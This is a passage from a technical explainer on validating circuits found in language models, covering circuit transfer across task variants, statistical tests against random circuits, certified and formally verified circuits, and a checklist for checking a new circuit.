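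Rai and colleagues take the failures as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms within one task. The seven pairs where neither circuit works on the other variant support this best. In the 86 pairs where only one does, that circuit may contain what both variants need. The noise estimate is also too small for this purpose, because they resampled the test prompts but not the prompts used to find the circuits. Given the instability that Méloux and colleagues found, a second circuit from the *same* variant might also fall short. Comparing two such circuits would show how many of the failures remain after accounting for this instability.

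A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit describes a single mechanism either. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Yet a circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, slightly above the entity-binding circuit's 0.60. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

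To separate such mixtures, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by which edges have large scores on each, then find one circuit per group. For the seven pairs without transfer, this put most prompts of the two variants into different groups, and in four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones.

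### Testing a circuit against random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned claims about circuits into statistical tests. A test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it if the data would be very unlikely under it. They applied three strict tests to two circuits in models compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models:

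- Equivalence. The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt, with the circuit ahead between 40 and 60% of the time.
- Independence. The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality, which checks for unnecessary edges. The null hypothesis is that removing a given edge changes performance more than removing most irrelevant edges does.

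A circuit passes if the test does *not* reject the null hypothesis. The compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed independence and minimality, and the Docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. (One table caption in the paper has the meaning of the tick marks reversed.)

Passing the equivalence test is weak evidence for a circuit if the test has little power to detect bad circuits, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure that power. A circuit can also fail the test when it differs only slightly from the model. For example, if the logit difference is 3.6 for the model and 3.5 for the circuit on every prompt, the circuit fails because its value is never the larger one.

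Their sufficiency test is more useful in practice. It asks whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, and here rejecting the null hypothesis counts in the circuit's favour:

```
H₀:  P(the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit) < 0.9
```

To build a random circuit, they add random paths from the embeddings to the logits until it has the required number of edges. Suppose a circuit of 500 edges is more faithful than 96 of 100 random circuits with 500 edges. If its true chance of winning were 0.9, it would win at least 96 times with a probability of

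```
P(X ≥ 96) = 0.024      for X ~ Binomial(100, 0.9)
```

This is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the circuit passes. With 95 wins the probability is 0.058, so the circuit fails. Winning 95% of the comparisons isn't enough because a circuit whose true chance of winning is 90% can do that by luck.

All four published circuits from trained models easily beat random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. However, even a large random circuit is likely to lack an essential edge. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9, it contains all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Beating random circuits of equal size is therefore a minimum requirement, and it doesn't show that a circuit is complete or the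 best of its size. The 75 copying circuits all beat 100 random sets of edges, but those sets didn't have to form connected paths, which made them even easier to beat.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether ablating a circuit does more damage than ablating a random one. Ablating each of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits from the rest of the model. But when they ablated with counterfactual values, ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model, which didn't happen when they ablated with zeros. They conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

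### What a guarantee covers

Two methods from 2026 offer mathematical guarantees. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that certain edges stay in a circuit when someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts in the dataset. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Make 1,000 reduced datasets by deleting each prompt with probability p.
2. Find a circuit from each.
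3. Keep an edge if its estimated chance of selection is above a threshold τ, with 99.9% confidence. Exclude it if its chance of being left out is above τ. Otherwise leave it undecided, which also keeps it out of the final circuit.

The number of edits covered is

```
r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋
```

The formula follows from the fact that an edit has no effect on a reduced dataset if the edited prompt is deleted. All r edited prompts are deleted with probability pʳ, so the edits can lower an edge's chance of selection by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that starts above τ therefore stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5. With τ at 0.95, this gives:

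| Prompts deleted | Prompts left from 1,000 | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 5 |
| 99% | 10 | 59 |

Covering more edits means finding each circuit from fewer prompts. The formula guarantees only that most circuits found from the reduced datasets would still include a certified edge after the edits. This is weaker than Anani and colleagues' claim that the edge keeps its status, since an edge with a 0.951 chance of being selected could drop to 0.949 after one edit and become undecided.

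The guarantee covers any edits, however unfavourable, but only a few of them. A completely new sample replaces every prompt, so a certificate for five edits doesn't rule out the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured. A certificate also doesn't show that a circuit is faithful, since a discovery method that always picked the same wrong edges would get a certificate for them.

In GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the discovery method, certification reduced the smallest circuit with 100% accuracy from 30% of the edges to 12.9% for IOI, and from 4% to 1% for greater-than. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best result, which favours their method. They expect it to work on larger language models but haven't tested it on any. Certification takes about 2.4 times as long as a single run, because it reuses computation between the reduced datasets.

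*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, instead uses software that can prove statements about a neural network. Its algorithms find circuits that provably agree with the model for every input in a continuous region, or for every replacement value in a continuous range. They can also guarantee several forms of minimality. The experiments use vision models. According to Anani and colleagues, the need for exact proofs limits the approach to small models and datasets, such as images of handwritten digits. It isn't yet an option for language models with billions of parameters.

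### Checking a new circuit

For an ordinary language model, the following checks are feasible with a gradient method:

1. Set aside test prompts and write at least one variant of the task, with a different sentence structure or number of items. Don't use either to choose the method's settings.
2. Compute and store the score of every edge on every prompt pair. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs, this is about 32 million numbers. Bootstrapping then only requires averaging them again, with no further runs of the model.
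3. Draw at least 100 bootstrap samples and build a circuit from each with the same selection rule. If the prompts come from a few templates, resample whole templates as well, since prompts from one template tend to behave alike.
4. Report the average Jaccard index and its range, the number of edges in the circuits and the overlap expected by chance. Also report the standard deviation of each selected edge's score across prompts and how often the bootstrap samples select it. If the overlap is low, try more prompts, and consider keeping only the edges that most samples select.
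5. Measure the final circuit's faithfulness on the test prompts, along with that of 100 random connected circuits with the same number of edges. With the 90% criterion, it has to beat at least 96 of them.
6. Test the circuit on the held-out variant and compare it with a circuit found from that variant. To estimate the noise, find several circuits from different samples of the variant and see how much their faithfulness differs. If the original circuit falls short by more than that, either limit the claim to the prompts it came from or find a new circuit from both variants. In the second case, check the variants separately, because the new circuit may combine two mechanisms.
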